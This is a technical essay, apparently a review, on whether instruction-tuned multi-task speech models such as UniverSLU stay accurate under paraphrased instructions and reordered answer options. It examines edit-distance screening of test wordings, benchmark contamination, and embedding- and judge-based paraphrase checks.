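# Robustness of instruction-tuned multi-task models to paraphrased instructions and reordered options

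## A model trained on fixed instructions, and the test it passed

A multi-task model is a single neural network that can do several tasks. A speech model of this kind might identify the emotion, the command, or the language in a recorded sentence. The same recording could be used for all three tasks, so the user has to specify which one they want, usually with a sentence of ordinary language called an instruction. A model is robust to paraphrase if its answers stay the same however the user words the instruction. Many prompts also list the possible answers, and a model is robust to reordering if changing the order of that list doesn't change which answer it picks.

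Models learn to follow instructions mostly through instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks, each described in natural language. Wei, Bosma and colleagues set the pattern for text models in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021). They wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset and formatted each training example with one drawn at random. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) followed a month later with a similar method, and its experiments suggested that using many diverse prompts is important. Speech models can be trained in the same way, with a recording added to each example. Arora, Chang and colleagues describe this in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025): the model receives a recording and an instruction that describes the task, and learns to produce the correct output.

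A *wording* is one phrasing of a task's instruction. It is *seen* if the training data included it and *unseen* if not. Two wordings are *paraphrases* if they describe the same task. For example, "Detecting emotional content in spoken utterance" and "Discern the feelings embedded in spoken utterance" both mean identifying the speaker's emotion. An *option list* is the set of possible answers as written in the prompt, such as neutral, happy, sad and angry. An *option label* is the symbol that goes with an option, such as A or 0. The label is separate from the option's content, so 0 can stand beside "neutral" in one prompt and "angry" in the next.

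In *UniverSLU*, Arora, Futami and colleagues (2023) tested a speech model's robustness to paraphrased instructions and reordered options. They trained it on a small, fixed set of instructions, then reworded the instructions and reordered the options, and found that accuracy hardly changed. Concluding from this small test that the model is robust requires several assumptions.

### New wording, new dataset, new task type

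Saying that a model generalises leaves open what it generalises to. For a model that follows instructions, there are at least three possibilities.

The mildest change is a new wording of the instruction for a known task. The kind of recordings and the possible answers stay the same.

A harder case is a new dataset for a known task type. A task type such as emotion recognition can have several datasets, each a collection of recordings with its own speakers, microphones and often its own set of answers. For this reason, Arora and colleagues count each combination of task type and dataset as a separate task. Their example is intent classification, which means working out what a user wants a voice assistant to do. In one collection of voice commands, the label for a request to turn off the lights is "deactivate_lights_none", while in another it is "switchlightoff". A model trained only on the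 first collection has never produced the second label.

Hardest is a new task type, where nothing in the training data called for that kind of judgement at all.

Success with one kind of unfamiliar instruction is weak evidence of success with the others. A model could handle every new wording by treating it as a variant of the nearest training instruction. That would work as long as the user wanted a known task, but it would fail on a new task type, where the nearest known task is the wrong one. Research on text models has therefore tested these cases separately. Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets by task type and held out a whole group at a time to measure performance on new task types. *OPT-IML* (2022) sorted its datasets into more than 100 categories to study generalisation within a category separately from generalisation across categories.

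The UniverSLU result about wordings belongs to the mildest case. Arora and colleagues also tried the two harder ones, with much poorer results.

### From task tokens to instructions

UniverSLU is an adaptation of Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022. Whisper's encoder turns sound into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It was trained on 680,000 hours of speech from the web, according to *Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings* (2025). Each new token depends on the encoder's vectors, the tokens already written, and a few prompt tokens at the start. UniverSLU uses these prompt tokens to control the model. Whisper came with two for choosing a task, one for transcription and one for translation.

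Arora and colleagues began by adding more. They gave each task type a token of its own, and did the same for each dataset, and then fine-tuned the entire network, about 762 million parameters, to respond to them. They call these tokens specifiers. In symbols, the model chooses the answer

Ŷ = argmax P(Y | X, S_lang, S_type, S_data)

where X is the recording, Y runs over possible answers, and the three S terms are the specifiers for language, task type and dataset. "Argmax" means that the model returns whichever Y has the highest probability. Because the decoder writes token by token, the probability of a whole answer is a product with one factor per token.

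One network handled 17 datasets, 12 task types and 9 languages, and on many of the datasets it matched or beat models that other groups had built for a single dataset. But a specifier is an arbitrary symbol that the user has to know. There is also exactly one way to ask for each task, so requests can't be paraphrased, and problems of wording arise only when natural language replaces the specifier.

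In the instruction version, the prompt contains a short description of the task followed by a numbered list of options, and the model answers with a number. For an emotion clip, the prompt might pair "Identifying emotions conveyed through speech" with a list in which 0 is sad, 1 is neutral, 2 is angry and 3 is happy. If the speaker is angry, the right output is 2. The numbers depend on the order of the list, so if another prompt lists angry first, the right output for the same clip is 0.

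There is no longer one prompt per task but an open-ended family of them, and the formulation deals with this by summing over a sample. In simplified notation,

P(Y | X, r) ≈ Σ P(Y | X, I) · P(I | r)

where r is the task and the sum runs over sampled instructions I, each one a description together with an option list. Nobody can enumerate every sentence that might ask for emotion recognition, so a modest number of generated sentences stands in for all of them. In practice this means pairing the training recordings with many different prompts.

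The formula treats the instruction as a nuisance variable to average out, and it does not require the separate terms to agree. The sum can be large when most wordings lead to the right answer and a few lead to a wrong one. But a user types one instruction and gets the answer that goes with that one term. The model had to be tested to find out whether the terms agree for wordings outside the sample.

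### Fifteen wordings and three orders

To test different wordings, Arora and colleagues trained a separate, smaller-scale model on three tasks. Fluent Speech Commands contains 30,043 spoken requests to a home assistant, which the model has to classify by intent. Google Speech Commands consists of single spoken keywords, such as "yes" and "down", in 12 classes. IEMOCAP holds about 12 hours of speech with emotion labels, which the team reduced to four: neutral, happy, sad and angry. They trained on four of its five recording sessions and tested on the fifth.

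The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the wordings. For each task type, they gave it a plain phrase, such as "emotion recognition of spoken utterance", and asked for 15 ways of saying it in natural language without changing the meaning. They repeated the query until they had enough sentences for training and testing, and they manually reviewed the results, keeping those that resembled what a user might write.

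The researchers give examples of instructions they rejected. For voice activity detection, which means deciding whether a recording contains any speech, they rejected ChatGPT's suggestion "Appraise if there are audible utterances in the audio" because it could cover sounds in general, including a dog barking. They also rejected "Assess if there is language spoken in the audio" because they thought it could be read as a request to identify *which* language. The people building the model therefore selected instructions carefully, using their own judgement of what each one meant.

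The team trained the model on fifteen wordings per task, each combined with three random orders of the option list, for 45 prompts per task. The team kept five other wordings per task for the test, and also tested two option orders.

The test wordings differed from the training wordings in grammar but not in register. For speech commands, training included "Recognizing speech command", "Decoding oral requests" and "Parsing spoken directives", while the test included "Understanding spoken instructions" and "Decode vocal orders". For emotion, "Grasping the emotional intent behind spoken words" was a training wording and "Perceive the emotion conveyed through speech" a test wording. Nearly all the training wordings are phrases built on an "-ing" form, while three of the five test wordings for each task are commands. All of them have the abstract, slightly ornate style of a chatbot, and a person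 who wanted to know whether a caller was upset would be more likely to type "is she angry?". Arora and colleagues drew both sets of wordings from the same generator and passed them through the same human filter. To keep the test wordings apart from the training ones, they also applied a threshold of 0.9 on edit distance (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another).

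### What the test found

| Dataset | Task | Seen wordings | Unseen wordings | Reordered options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent Speech Commands | intent of a request | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| IEMOCAP | emotion of the speaker | 73.9% | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| Google Speech Commands | spoken keyword | 99.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

Changing the instructions barely affected accuracy. On the two command datasets, the scores were identical to one decimal place. On IEMOCAP, accuracy was 0.4 points lower with unseen wordings than with seen ones. That is about five clips, since the test session holds 1,241 according to *ISA-Bench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that uses the same session. Reordering the options gave a slightly higher score than the seen wordings did, which suggests that differences of this size are noise.

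IEMOCAP deserves more attention than the other two datasets. The command datasets are easy for a model of this quality, since the best single-purpose systems had already reached 99.7% and 98.6% on them. On IEMOCAP's emotion clips, the best single-purpose system reached only 79.2%, and UniverSLU got about one clip in four wrong under every condition. New wording could more easily have hurt performance there, but the average shows no drop.

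In the first version of the paper, the prompts had no option list. The model read a description and wrote out the label itself, and the researchers tested two unseen wordings per task instead of five. Results on the two command datasets were similar to the later ones, at 99.7% and 99.0%, but emotion recognition reached only 61.7%, against 74.7% for the 17-dataset model with specifiers. The authors noted this exception and still concluded that the model generalised well to unseen phrases.

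Differences in training data, rather than wording, may explain part of that 13-point gap. The specifier model was trained on many more datasets, with extra copies of the emotion clips, and no single model was tested on both seen and unseen wordings. A later ablation (a run with one component removed) gives a cleaner comparison. It used a different prompt layout from the table above, and accuracy on IEMOCAP fell from 72.8% with the option list to 61.5% without it, a loss of 11.3 points, or about 140 clips.

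The list of options therefore helps a great deal on the one dataset where there was room for it to help. It is not obvious why, since the specifier models reached 73.4% and 74.7% on the same clips without a list. Perhaps a description like "Uncovering and categorizing the emotional response in speech" is vague to a decoder that learned to write transcripts, and naming four emotions makes the task clearer. A prompt with a list specifies the task in both the sentence and the options, so the stability in the table should not be attributed to an understanding of the sentence alone.

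*UniverSLU* (Arora, Futami and colleagues, 2024) makes a more confident claim. The version published in June 2024 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, states that the approach "can generalize to new task descriptions for the seen tasks during inference". New descriptions of tasks seen in training are the mildest kind of novelty, and the results averaged over these wordings support the claim.

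### The larger models

Arora and colleagues also trained instruction versions on 14 and then 17 datasets. Because they had so much more data, they used fewer prompts per task type, with ten wordings in two option orders each. The training set was still nearly 20 times the size of the specifier model's. Switching from specifiers to instructions mostly did no harm. The 17-dataset instruction model stayed at 99.9% on language identification and 100% on accents, and it cut the error rate on synthetic speech detection from 2.0% to 0.9%.

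On some other datasets, scores were lower with instructions than with specifiers. On SNIPS, a small set of voice assistant requests, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) fell from 92.3 with specifiers to 63.5 with instructions. The SNIPS test set has only 166 utterances and the authors describe its results as slightly unstable, but a drop of almost 29 points is hard to attribute to the small sample. On one of the two sarcasm datasets, the score fell from 73.6 to 66.3.

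The worst case is ESC-50, a collection of 2,000 environmental recordings in 50 classes such as a barking dog or pouring water. An instruction model scored 2.0% on it, the same as random guessing. The specifier versions had scored 39.5% with 14 datasets and 73.0% with 17, so the network could do much better on these recordings. The prompt format may be to blame, though this is a guess. The paper's sample prompts identify ESC-50's options with codes such as "audio_class:17" instead of names. If the training prompts did too, the decoder could not use the meaning of the option text to match it to a sound, and because the lists were shuffled, it could not rely on a fixed option number either. Whatever the cause, the score shows that an instruction with an option list does not guarantee a usable model, even for a task that was in the training data.

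New datasets of known task types were one of two harder kinds of novelty, and scores on them lay between 38.8 and 44.6. These datasets included SNIPS, which the 14-dataset model had not trained on, and a collection of emotional Arabic speech with the same four emotions as IEMOCAP. Random choice gives 25% among four emotions and about 17% among the six SNIPS intents, so some of what the model learned had carried over, but the scores were far below the same network's scores on datasets it had trained on.

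The team chose dialogue act classification as the new task type. The model reads an utterance from a conversation and decides whether the speaker is asking a question, giving information, directing someone to do something, or committing to do something. The instruction models scored 17.6% and 19.3%. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the most common category would score 45.5%.

A score below chance is stranger than a score at chance, because random guessing on the dataset's 4,758 utterances would score within a point or two of 25% almost every time. The models must have been following some pattern that had little to do with the question. Favoring one of the rarer categories or a particular number would be enough to produce such a score.

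Arora and colleagues report that the models nonetheless gave a valid option in the required format 100% of the time, including on the unseen task type. They compared UniverSLU with SALMONN, a much larger model of 13 billion parameters that joins speech encoders to a text language model. On Arabic speech commands, SALMONN never produced one of the listed options, though they add that the comparison is not entirely fair because SALMONN had no training on these tasks. But the dialogue act result shows that a model can recognize that the answer should be a number from 0 to 3, supply one every time, and still do worse than random guessing. Following the format of an instruction with unseen wording is therefore not evidence that the model has understood the wording.

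### The question since then

UniverSLU's design is now old. Its decoder came from a speech recogniser and had never learned to read instructions. Arora and colleagues proposed using a pretrained language model instead as future work, and *UniWhisper* (2026) does this by connecting Whisper's encoder to a small text model, Qwen3-0.6B. Most systems of the past few years start from a text model that already follows instructions and attach a speech encoder to it. In their survey, Arora and colleagues report that such models, given diverse enough instruction data, can perform some tasks that were absent from it, which UniverSLU could not do.

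Newer models are still sensitive to changes in the form of instructions and the order of options. Li and colleagues examined nine audio-language models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that even the best performed worse when the form of the instruction changed. They also object that published evaluations of these models mostly use instruction forms from the training data, so the scores are an upper bound on the performance a user will get. In *Hearing the Order*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling the options changed the scores of audio-language models by up to 24%, and that all six models they tested were affected.

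The effect of training on fixed wordings is also unsettled for text models. In *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, Choi (2026) fine-tuned models on a single instruction for a search task and then tested them on paraphrases of it. Sensitivity, measured as the standard deviation of the score across wordings, fell by roughly 54% to 71% in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. At 8 billion there was no reliable change, and the outcome depended on which instruction the training had used. UniverSLU is smaller than any of these models and was trained on 15 wordings instead of one, so its flat scores fit the pattern for small models. Choi's measure, like the UniverSLU table, compares scores rather than individual answers.

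### From the scores to robustness

The UniverSLU table shows that the model is robust only if five premises hold. The 2023 experiment did not test most of them.

1. *The test wordings are new.* They differ from the training wordings by enough that success on them is not just success on the training set again. The support for this is the edit-distance threshold, which compares spelling.

2. *They mean the same.* If a test wording asks for something else, a changed answer may be correct and an unchanged one may be a mistake. The researchers' reading by hand is the support here, and it leaves some doubtful cases. "Identify the motive embedded in speech" is one of the test wordings for intent classification, but the motive for switching on the lights might be that it is dark.

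3. *The model reads them.* A model that ignored the sentence and inferred the task from the option list would be perfectly stable under paraphrase. With three tasks whose options do not overlap, a list that contains "angry" and "sad" settles the matter without any help from the wording.

4. *Equal accuracy means unchanged answers.* Two runs can each get about 74% of the clips right without getting the same clips right. A user who rephrases a question cares about the answer to that question, and an average does not reveal whether it changed.

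5. *Two option orders stand for all orders.* Four emotions can be listed in 24 ways. The 12 classes of Google Speech Commands can be listed in 479,001,600.

6. *Therefore the model is robust* to paraphrased instructions and to reordered options.

One premise can be false while the others are true. If the fifth is false, the model may still be robust to paraphrase. If the third is false, the model's stability is real and may be convenient for someone who wants only these three tasks, but it isn't evidence that the model can follow an instruction.

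## Edit distance as a screen for new wordings

The first premise is that UniverSLU's test wordings were new to the model. To support this, Arora and colleagues read the wordings themselves and calculated the edit distance between the test and training wordings. Nobody else can repeat their reading, but they published the wordings for these three tasks, so others can redo the calculation.

### Counting edits

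Vladimir Levenshtein introduced edit distance, often called Levenshtein distance, in 1965 in work on error-correcting codes. It is the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. The distance from "vocal" to "voiced" is three, since the change requires inserting an i after the o, replacing the a with an e, and replacing the l with a d.

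For two short words, trial and error is enough to find the shortest route. For two sentences there are far too many routes to try, so the standard method works up from the beginnings of the strings. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one string and the first j letters of the other. If one of the two beginnings is empty, the distance is just the length of the other, so d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three values already known:

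d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }

Here c is 0 if letter i of the first string is the same as letter j of the second, and 1 if it is not. The first term stands for deleting a letter, the second for inserting one, and the third for keeping or replacing one. For "vocal" and "voiced" the recurrence fills this grid:

| | – | v | o | i | c | e | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
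| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| v | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| o | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| c | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| l | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The edit distance is in the bottom right cell, where the two c's meet. It is 1 because "voc" and "voic" differ by one inserted letter.

The same recurrence works on any symbols, including whole words. Counted in words, "vocal commands" is one edit from "voiced commands". The distance is at least the difference in length between the two strings, since every extra symbol requires an insertion, and at most the length of the longer string.

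### The 0.9 rule

A raw edit count means little without the lengths of the strings. Fisman, Grogin and colleagues (2022), in *The Normalized Edit Distance with Uniform Operation Costs is a Metric*, give two examples of string pairs that are four edits apart. The strings "aabcde" and "abpcg" hardly resemble each other, while the other pair are 100-letter strings with the same first 96 letters. Most users of edit distance therefore divide it by some length.

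Arora and colleagues divide by the length of the unseen wording. Their condition is that the average distance from the training wordings, divided by that length, exceeds 0.9 for every dataset. In symbols,

(1/n) Σ d(u, tᵢ) / |u| > 0.9

where u is the unseen wording, |u| is its length, and t₁ to tₙ are the training wordings for the same task. With 15 training wordings, n is 15, although the published list for intent classification has only 14.

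The paper does not specify whether the symbols are letters or words, or whether each test wording has to pass or only the average over a dataset. The published wordings for speech commands help narrow this down. All 15 training wordings and all five test wordings for that task have three words each. "Understanding spoken instructions" shares "spoken" with three of the training wordings and "instructions" with two others. If edits are counted in words, five training wordings are two edits away and the other ten are three. The average of 2.67, divided by three, gives 0.89, which is just too low. "Identify spoken instructions" gets the same score. The other three test wordings score 0.93, 0.93 and 0.96, and the average of all five is 0.92.

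The condition holds for the dataset as a whole if edit distance is measured in words, though it fails for two of the five wordings. If distance is measured in letters, it fails both for the dataset and for individual wordings. "Understanding spoken instructions" averages roughly 0.65, and the five wordings together average about 0.8. The team most likely counted words and averaged over each dataset.

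How strict a threshold of 0.9 is depends heavily on whether edits are counted in letters or words. In letters, it would be very strict for phrases of similar length, because unrelated English phrases share many letters by accident. Turning "Capturing voice-activated orders" into "Understanding spoken instructions" takes at most 27 edits over 33 characters, a distance of no more than 0.82, although the phrases have no word in common. In words, the threshold is much looser, because any change to a word makes it a completely different symbol. The test wording "Decode vocal orders" scores 0.93, although all three of its words, one with a different ending, appear in the training wordings "Decoding oral requests", "Analyzing vocal instructions" and "Capturing voice-activated orders".

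### What gets through

Suppose someone proposed "Emotion recognition" as a new wording for the emotion task. The model has already seen this phrase in training, as the first two words of "Emotion recognition of spoken utterance". Turning the short phrase into the long one takes 20 character insertions, and dividing by the short phrase's 19 characters gives 1.05, which is above 0.9. Counted in words, the distance is three insertions divided by two words, or 1.5. A difference in length adds edits on its own, and dividing by the length of the shorter string makes them count for more.

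The second weakness comes from averaging, which can hide a close match. The published test wording "Detecting emotional content in spoken utterance" is close to the training wording "Understanding the emotional content of spoken utterance". They differ by 14 character edits, or 0.30 of the test wording's length. Counted in words, they differ by three edits, or 0.50 of its length. But the test wording's average word-level distance from all 15 training wordings is 0.98, because most of the others are longer sentences with a different structure.

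Even an exact copy of a training wording can therefore pass. If the "new" wording is identical to one of 15 training wordings, that one contributes a distance of zero, so the other 14 need an average ratio above 0.9 × 15/14, or about 0.964, for the overall average to exceed the threshold. Some training wordings meet this condition. "Emotion recognition of spoken utterance", copied from the training list, scores 1.23 in words because it is the shortest wording on that list. "Decoding oral requests" is no shorter than the other wordings for its task, which all have three words, but it shares no word with any of them, so a copy of it scores 14/15, or 0.93.

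A glance at the two lists shows that none of UniverSLU's 15 test wordings is a copy, but the 0.9 is not enough to establish this.

### Distance in letters and distance in meaning

The discussion so far covers only whether a wording is new. Edit distance has almost no connection with meaning, so the second premise, that the wording describes the same task, needs a different kind of evidence.

Two sentences can mean the same thing without sharing a word. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives the example of "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do". Conversely, deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" removes only four characters, including a space, but reverses the advice.

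Adding a negation would also change a speech task with only a small edit. "Name an emotion that the speaker shows" and "Name an emotion that the speaker does not show" are nearly the same string, but every right answer to the first is wrong for the second. If an experimenter mistook them for paraphrases, a model that answered both alike would appear stable.

UniverSLU's wordings include a less contrived example. "Perceive the emotion conveyed through speech" is a test wording for emotion recognition, and "Decipher the objective conveyed through speech" is one for intent classification. They differ in only two of their six words but specify different tasks. The emotion wording shares no words with "Capturing and recognizing emotional cues in spoken utterance", which specifies the same task.

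A fair test therefore doesn't require a large distance, since an instruction the model can follow may differ by only a few letters from one it can't. A large distance also doesn't guarantee a fair test. "Tell me a joke about penguins" shares no word with any of the emotion wordings and scores 1.3 against them, higher than the real test wording above. Only a person who reads it would keep it out of the test set, so the team's manual inspection matters more than the formula. The inspection evidently had some effect, since the researchers threw out some of ChatGPT's suggestions. But the readers had built the model themselves, and they did not measure how often a second reader would have agreed with them.

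### Repairing the arithmetic

Two of these faults are easy to fix. Using the distance to the nearest training wording instead of the average catches copies and close variants. Dividing by the length of the longer string stops short wordings from scoring high just for being short. The table applies both changes to four of the wordings discussed so far, plus one that a real user might type. Distances are counted in words and measured against the 15 training wordings for emotion. The last column shows whether each pair of neighbouring words occurs in any of those training wordings.

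| Proposed wording | What it is | Average distance over own length | Nearest distance over longer length | Word pairs found in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition of spoken utterance | exact copy | 1.23 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Emotion recognition | fragment of a training wording | 3.80 | 0.60 | 1 of 1 |
| Detecting emotional content in spoken utterance | published test wording | 0.98 | 0.43 | 3 of 5 |
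| How does the speaker feel? | plain request | 1.47 | 0.88 | 0 of 4 |
| Tell me a joke about penguins | unrelated request | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 |

The published formula gives the real test wording the lowest score of the five, lower even than the exact copy. The repaired distance correctly gives the copy zero, but it still gives the fragment 0.60, as if more than half of it were new. Only the word pairs show that the model has seen all of the fragment. No column distinguishes the plain request from the joke.

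The repairs also change what the threshold means, so a cut-off chosen for one formula can't simply carry over to another. If the average stays and only the division changes, "Detecting emotional content in spoken utterance" drops from 0.98 to 0.75 and fails.

A distance is a metric if it is zero only for identical strings, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third string is never shorter than the direct route. UniverSLU's formula fails the second condition because it divides by the length of only one of the two strings. The distance from "Emotion recognition" to the full training wording is 1.05, but in the other direction the same 20 edits are divided by 39 characters instead of 19, which gives 0.51.

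Dividing the number of edits by the longer string's length restores symmetry but still breaks the triangle inequality. For example, "ab" and "ba" are each one edit from "aba", so each is at distance 1/3 from it. But "ab" and "ba" are two edits apart and both have length two, so the distance between them is 1, more than the 2/3 it takes to go through "aba". Fisman and colleagues prove that the inequality holds if the number of edits is instead divided by the number of steps in the route from one string to the other, counting each unchanged letter as a step, and the distance is the smallest such ratio over all routes. The best route from "ab" to "ba" deletes the a, keeps the b and adds an a. That is two edits in three steps, so the distance is 2/3, the same as going through "aba".

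The triangle inequality matters little when screening against 15 training wordings, because one can compute every distance and take the smallest. It becomes useful for selecting a varied test set from hundreds of candidates by their distances from one another, because without it two wordings can both be close to a third and still be scored as completely different from each other.

Comparing a prompt with the nearest text in a corpus is already common practice elsewhere. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) tested whether some paraphrased prompts worked better because they resembled a model's training data. They used a keyword search to find the closest text to each prompt in a web corpus of 350 billion tokens, then scored the overlap with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.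 Overlap was typically below 0.5, and they found no evidence that the better prompts worked better because they were closer to training text.

Their web corpus was only a stand-in, since the real training data of most language models is not public. UniverSLU is unusual because Whisper had never been trained to follow written instructions, so the published lists are a nearly complete record of the instructions in the model's training data. For a speech model built on a text model, "unseen" can only mean absent from the instruction tuning, because the text model's earlier training data may have contained the same sentence many times.

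### Lessons from leaked exam questions

Language model developers have a related problem when they test models on public sets of questions, because the scores are too high if those questions are in the training data. They usually guard against this by searching the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in the test questions.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, found a simple way past this defence. They had a language model rephrase each test question, and rephrase it again if an overlap check caught it, then trained on the results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. In a separate trial with 200 pairs of questions in each of three subjects, a search for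 shared 10-grams detected none of the rephrased questions, for an F1 score of zero.

Arora and colleagues used nearly the same procedure to produce UniverSLU's test wordings. They also asked a language model for paraphrases and kept the ones that were different enough from the originals as strings. They call the results unseen instructions, while the paraphrases from the earlier procedure are called leaked questions.

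An exam question is supposed to be new in content, so a paraphrase of it in the training data is a leak. A test of robustness to paraphrase, however, needs wordings that mean the same as the training ones, so a shared meaning is no reason to reject them. But two wordings can be very similar for a model even when the string distance between them is large. Yang and colleagues' model had learned most of what it needed from text that shared no run of ten words with the test. High accuracy on a wording many edits away from the training ones may therefore require very little generalisation.

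Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found a similar result in training data that nobody had rephrased on purpose. They searched the data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. When they ran the filters that model developers use over these pairs, the best filter removed 6.5% of them. They also fine-tuned the model on rewritten versions of half of the reasoning benchmark MuSR, and accuracy rose by about 20 points, much as it did with exact copies. Accuracy barely changed when they trained the model on texts that resembled the questions without posing the same problem.

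Developers know about this gap. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a search for matching 8-grams and states that this search will miss paraphrased or translated items.

These filters also work poorly on short instructions. UniverSLU's longest test wordings have seven words, so a filter that looks for runs of eight, ten or 13 words would miss even an exact copy. Pairs or triples of words suit instructions better. Leaving out the option list is also important, because every UniverSLU prompt for a task contains the same options. Yang and colleagues show two different algebra questions that an n-gram check confuses because both offer the same four answers.

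### Embeddings and judges

If strings are the wrong thing to compare, one could try to compare meanings directly. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. (The embeddings usually come from a separate network, so they need not match the internal representations of the model under test.)

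Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, used embeddings to build one of the more careful paraphrase sets. They studied robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. For each of 40 tasks, a language model wrote ten candidates in each of five styles. The team used a second language model to check that each candidate still described exactly the same task, and also required a cosine similarity of at least 0.55 with the training instruction. From the candidates that passed, they chose seven per style by max-min selection, which repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest neighbour among those already chosen is farthest away. This spreads out the set and avoids near-duplicates.

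The average cosine with the training instruction was 0.95 for wordings that only swapped in synonyms, 0.86 for those with a new sentence structure, and 0.81 for conversational ones, which the team held back from training. This order is sensible, but the cosine was close to useless as a check on meaning. The judge caught 115 of the 118 rejected candidates, and the cosine floor caught three. One rejected candidate changed the robot's instruction from placing an object carefully to dropping it, yet its cosine was 0.93, higher than that of most legitimate paraphrases.

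No threshold fixes this. Yang and colleagues found that a cut-off of 0.8 identified rephrased questions well in abstract algebra but missed many in sociology, while 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra. Spiesberger and colleagues found that even among pairs scoring above 0.8, only 60% to 85% were the same problem in different words.

Both teams ended up with the same two-step method, which works much better. Embeddings find the nearest candidates, and a language model decides which of them match. Yang and colleagues' version had F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.97 on rephrased English questions. Spiesberger and colleagues tested their language-model judge on 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the others, though it was weaker where one problem was only part of another.

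Instructions may be harder to judge than exam questions. A member of Li, Tan and colleagues' team read 240 paraphrases that the language-model judge had approved and decided that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. That is a lot of disagreement with a judge that was told to be strict, but it is one reader's opinion, and the reader knew the study's hypotheses. When the team recalculated its results without the disputed pairs, the results stayed within their original margins of error. Still, a language model's approval does not prove that two instructions are equivalent.

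Requiring a larger edit distance also makes automatic checks of meaning less reliable for the wordings that pass the screen. *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation* (2022) sorted candidate paraphrases into four groups by their normalised edit distance from the original sentence. Automatic measures of paraphrase quality agreed less with human raters as the distance grew, and the agreement fell sharply in the farthest group.

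String distance does sometimes predict which wordings cause trouble. Li, Tan and colleagues measured how much paraphrases overlapped with the training instruction in three-letter sequences. For the weakest of three robot policies, they found a rank correlation of 0.36 between this overlap and the policy's success. With embeddings, the correlation was 0.47. (A value of 1 would mean that the closest wordings always worked best.) For another policy both figures were 0.21, and for the third there was no relation. How new a wording is therefore depends partly on the model, so a distance computed from the text alone can only be a rough guide.

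### What would justify the word "unseen"

None of UniverSLU's test wordings appears verbatim on the training lists, so they are unseen in that sense. A stronger claim would need several checks, because each misses something that another catches.

The most informative measure of a test wording's novelty is its edit distance to the nearest training wording, divided by the length of the longer of the two, with the units stated. The comparison should include the training wordings for every task, since the model trained on all the tasks at once. A count of word pairs shared with the training wordings would reveal repeated fragments such as "Emotion recognition". Reporting both figures for each of the 15 test wordings would be better than reporting a single average, and would take one small table.

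A lookup test would be a useful addition. Li, Tan and colleagues matched each of 1,398 paraphrases to the most similar of ten training instructions by counting three-letter sequences, which picked the right task 95.5% of the time. Accuracy was 75.7% on the hardest group, restructured sentences for tasks that differed only in where an object stood. If such a program can sort an experiment's test wordings into the right tasks, succeeding on them requires only matching spelling. The wordings it sorts incorrectly deserve the most attention.

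A language model can discard new wordings that obviously change the meaning, but people who did not build the system should read the rest. These readers need a concrete question, which for UniverSLU could be whether someone following the new wording, with the same recording and options, would always have to choose the same answer as under the original. That would settle doubtful cases such as "Identify the motive embedded in speech" better than a general impression of similarity. Mixing in a few negated instructions and a few from other tasks would show whether the readers were paying attention.

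The last requirement is that some of the test wordings come from a different source than the training wordings. UniverSLU used the same chatbot for both, and a language model wrote even the conversational set in the robot study, which the study lists as a limitation. A few dozen requests typed by people who had never seen the training list would probably include many like "How does the speaker feel?", which shares no word pair with anything the model was trained on.

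## How much accuracy unseen wordings cost

UniverSLU lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy on unseen wordings, but the same chatbot wrote both those wordings and the training ones. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested text models on instructions written by people who had not helped build the models. All five models did worse overall, by 2.2 to 5.6 points.

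### Instructions from 36 graduate students

Thirty-six graduate students in natural language processing, all with some experience of instruction-tuned models, wrote the instructions. For each task, 12 of them wrote one instruction each, in the words they would use themselves. The main experiment used 160 of the resulting 319 instructions, with 20 for the multiple-choice exam MMLU and 140 for 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a selection from a large benchmark that many research groups built.

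For comparison, Sun and colleagues searched the models' training collections by hand for wordings general enough to fit any task of the same broad type. They found 103 for Flan-T5, 51 for Alpaca and 28 for T0++. One begins "Pick one category for the following text" and then lists the options.

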